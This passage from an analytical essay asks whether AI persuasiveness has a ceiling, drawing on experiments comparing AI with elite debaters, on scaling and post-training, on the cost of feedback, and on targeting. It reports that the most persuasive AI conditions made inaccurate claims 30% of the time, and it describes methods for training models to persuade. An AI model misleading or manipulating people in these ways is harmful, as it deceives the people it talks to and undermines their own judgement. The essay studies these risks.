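Chess, by contrast, has several levels of skill, each of which almost always beats the one below. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. The best programs are rated roughly 750 points above the world champion, so they should score about 99% against the champion. The champion should do about as well against a strong club player.

Persuasion is very different. The AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points. Suppose, for illustration, that changes of opinion vary from listener to listener with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then one of the AI's listeners, chosen at random, would have moved further than one of a debater's only about 56% of the time.

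But variation among listeners can hide a difference in skill without limiting how large that difference can be. The AI's lead was small compared with this variation, yet it was about half the size of the debaters' total effect. Speed also mattered in typed argument, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting a low ceiling. They admit that they are unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. Their narrower prediction about self-interest still stands, though, because participants had to give up so little in the experiments.

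Resistance to changing one's mind is another reason to expect a ceiling. People defend opinions that are part of who they are, such as a religion or loyalty to a party, and may treat a good argument against them as an attack. The experiments count against the simplest version of this idea, because the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who initially supported the proposal less (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of support and 3.7 at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues note that supporters may have had less room to increase their support.

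The experiments also favoured opinions that can change. The debaters chose topics they expected to argue well, and the earlier studies of AI models used issues on which people were known to change their minds or on which support was moderate. None of the experiments tried to persuade participants to give up their faith. Outside the laboratory, rival campaigns respond to each other, so two equally persuasive machines on opposite sides could leave opinion roughly where it was.

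### Larger models and better training

If persuasion had no ceiling nearby, we might expect it to improve quickly as AI models grow. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to leading commercial systems. The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, and 25,982 people each read one message or none.

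A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points on the fitted line. The gain may be smaller for the largest models. According to Bocconi University's summary of the version published in 2025, the best-fitting curve predicts that models ten times the size of the leading ones would gain less than one point. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

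Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherent English, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were assigned. Once the researchers controlled for these basics, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores on the basics, so the researchers expected a ceiling of about 12 points. They had not trained any model to persuade, and they warned that such training could raise the ceiling.

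It was also a ceiling for single messages. In the later comparison of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. Persuasiveness still rose slowly with model size, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, a gain of 4.6 points, the AI's lead over the debaters, would take nearly 800 times as much computation.

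Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models and raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies at each turn were too similar to leave much choice.

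Training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive. Many of those conversations may have succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade. If so, copying them may teach a model little about how to persuade, just as reading only the biographies of successful founders may teach someone little about how to found a religion.

The researchers estimated from all the combinations they tried that the most persuasive AI would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The 15.9 estimate is well above the earlier ceiling of 12, so that ceiling was specific to the format. It is not a limit either, since it covers only the methods available in early 2025. But the newer models in the contests with debaters moved opinion by about 13 points. The topics differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable,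 but they show no sign of a rapid rise.

Accuracy also fell as persuasiveness increased. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average. Participants in a single experiment seldom notice the errors, but someone who relies on an AI for months has more chances to.

### Slow and noisy feedback

A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn each result with certainty, but a program learning to persuade needs people, whose reactions are noisy. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably testing whether one version is one point better than another takes about 6,300 conversations per version. At the rate the contests paid, the participants alone would cost about £35,000.

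Lasting persuasion is much harder to measure. About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had faded after five to ten months. If a one-point difference between versions also shrank to a seventh of its size, detecting it would take 49 times as many people (7²), or more than 300,000 for each version, and the result would come half a year later. By then the company would probably have replaced both versions. The sample size and delay are a serious obstacle to training an AI to win followers for life, and a good reason to doubt that persuasion will improve as chess programs did.

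But many useful results arrive sooner, and sales, donations, petition signatures and time spent in an app are all easy to count. Suppose a shop's chatbot talks to a million customers a day and 5% of them buy. The shop could reliably detect an improvement to 5.1% after about 1.5 million conversations, or a day and a half. A company with that many customers gets far more feedback than any human salesman ever had. The UK's AI Security Institute evidently considers such data valuable. It does not allow the release of most transcripts from the contests with debaters, partly because transcripts marked with their results could help train persuasive models.

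The training signal must match the goal, though. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased signing (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). Filling the conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions effectively but was the least effective method for getting signatures. A chatbot trained on opinion surveys might therefore fail to sell anything, and one trained on sales might not change customers' beliefs.

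Simulated listeners could supply feedback more cheaply. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that practised on another language model and became much better at persuading it. The improvement carried over to two other language models not used in training, so the small model had not merely learned one listener's quirks, but it remained less persuasive than leading models. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a final yes or no gives little information about which remark made the difference. They read a simulated listener's internal state after every turn, which can't be done with a real customer, and reward the persuader for each step. Whether either method works on people depends on how closely the simulated listeners resemble them, as with the rehearsed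 conversations that Mowshowitz imagines.

### Three ways to outdo a human persuader

An AI could achieve more than the best human persuader by having a greater effect in each conversation, talking to more people at once, or choosing better targets.

Randomised experiments support the claim that AI persuades more per conversation than the best humans, but only in typed exchanges with paid strangers about policies and small donations. AI's lead was far smaller than a chess program's lead over a champion, and it disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed. There is no comparable evidence that AI outdoes the best humans in face-to-face conversation, in hard bargaining or at persuading people to make major sacrifices.

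An AI could almost certainly talk to more people than a human persuader can. At 14 minutes per conversation, a human debater can hold about 34 in an eight-hour day, so a million conversations a day would take about 29,000 debaters. An AI only as persuasive as an average canvasser could still change more minds than any human in history. But it would need a million people willing to talk, and few people who see an advertisement for such a conversation accept.

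An AI could plausibly persuade more people by choosing its targets better, but this is largely untested. Suppose half the people it contacts already sympathise with a petition, and a conversation raises signing by 35 points among them and by 4 among everyone else. The average gain is 19.5 points, close to the 19.7 in the second petition experiment. An AI that could recognise sympathisers beforehand and talk only to them would collect about 80% more additional signatures per conversation with the same argument. The experiments could not show whether AI is better than people at choosing targets, because they assigned listeners at random.
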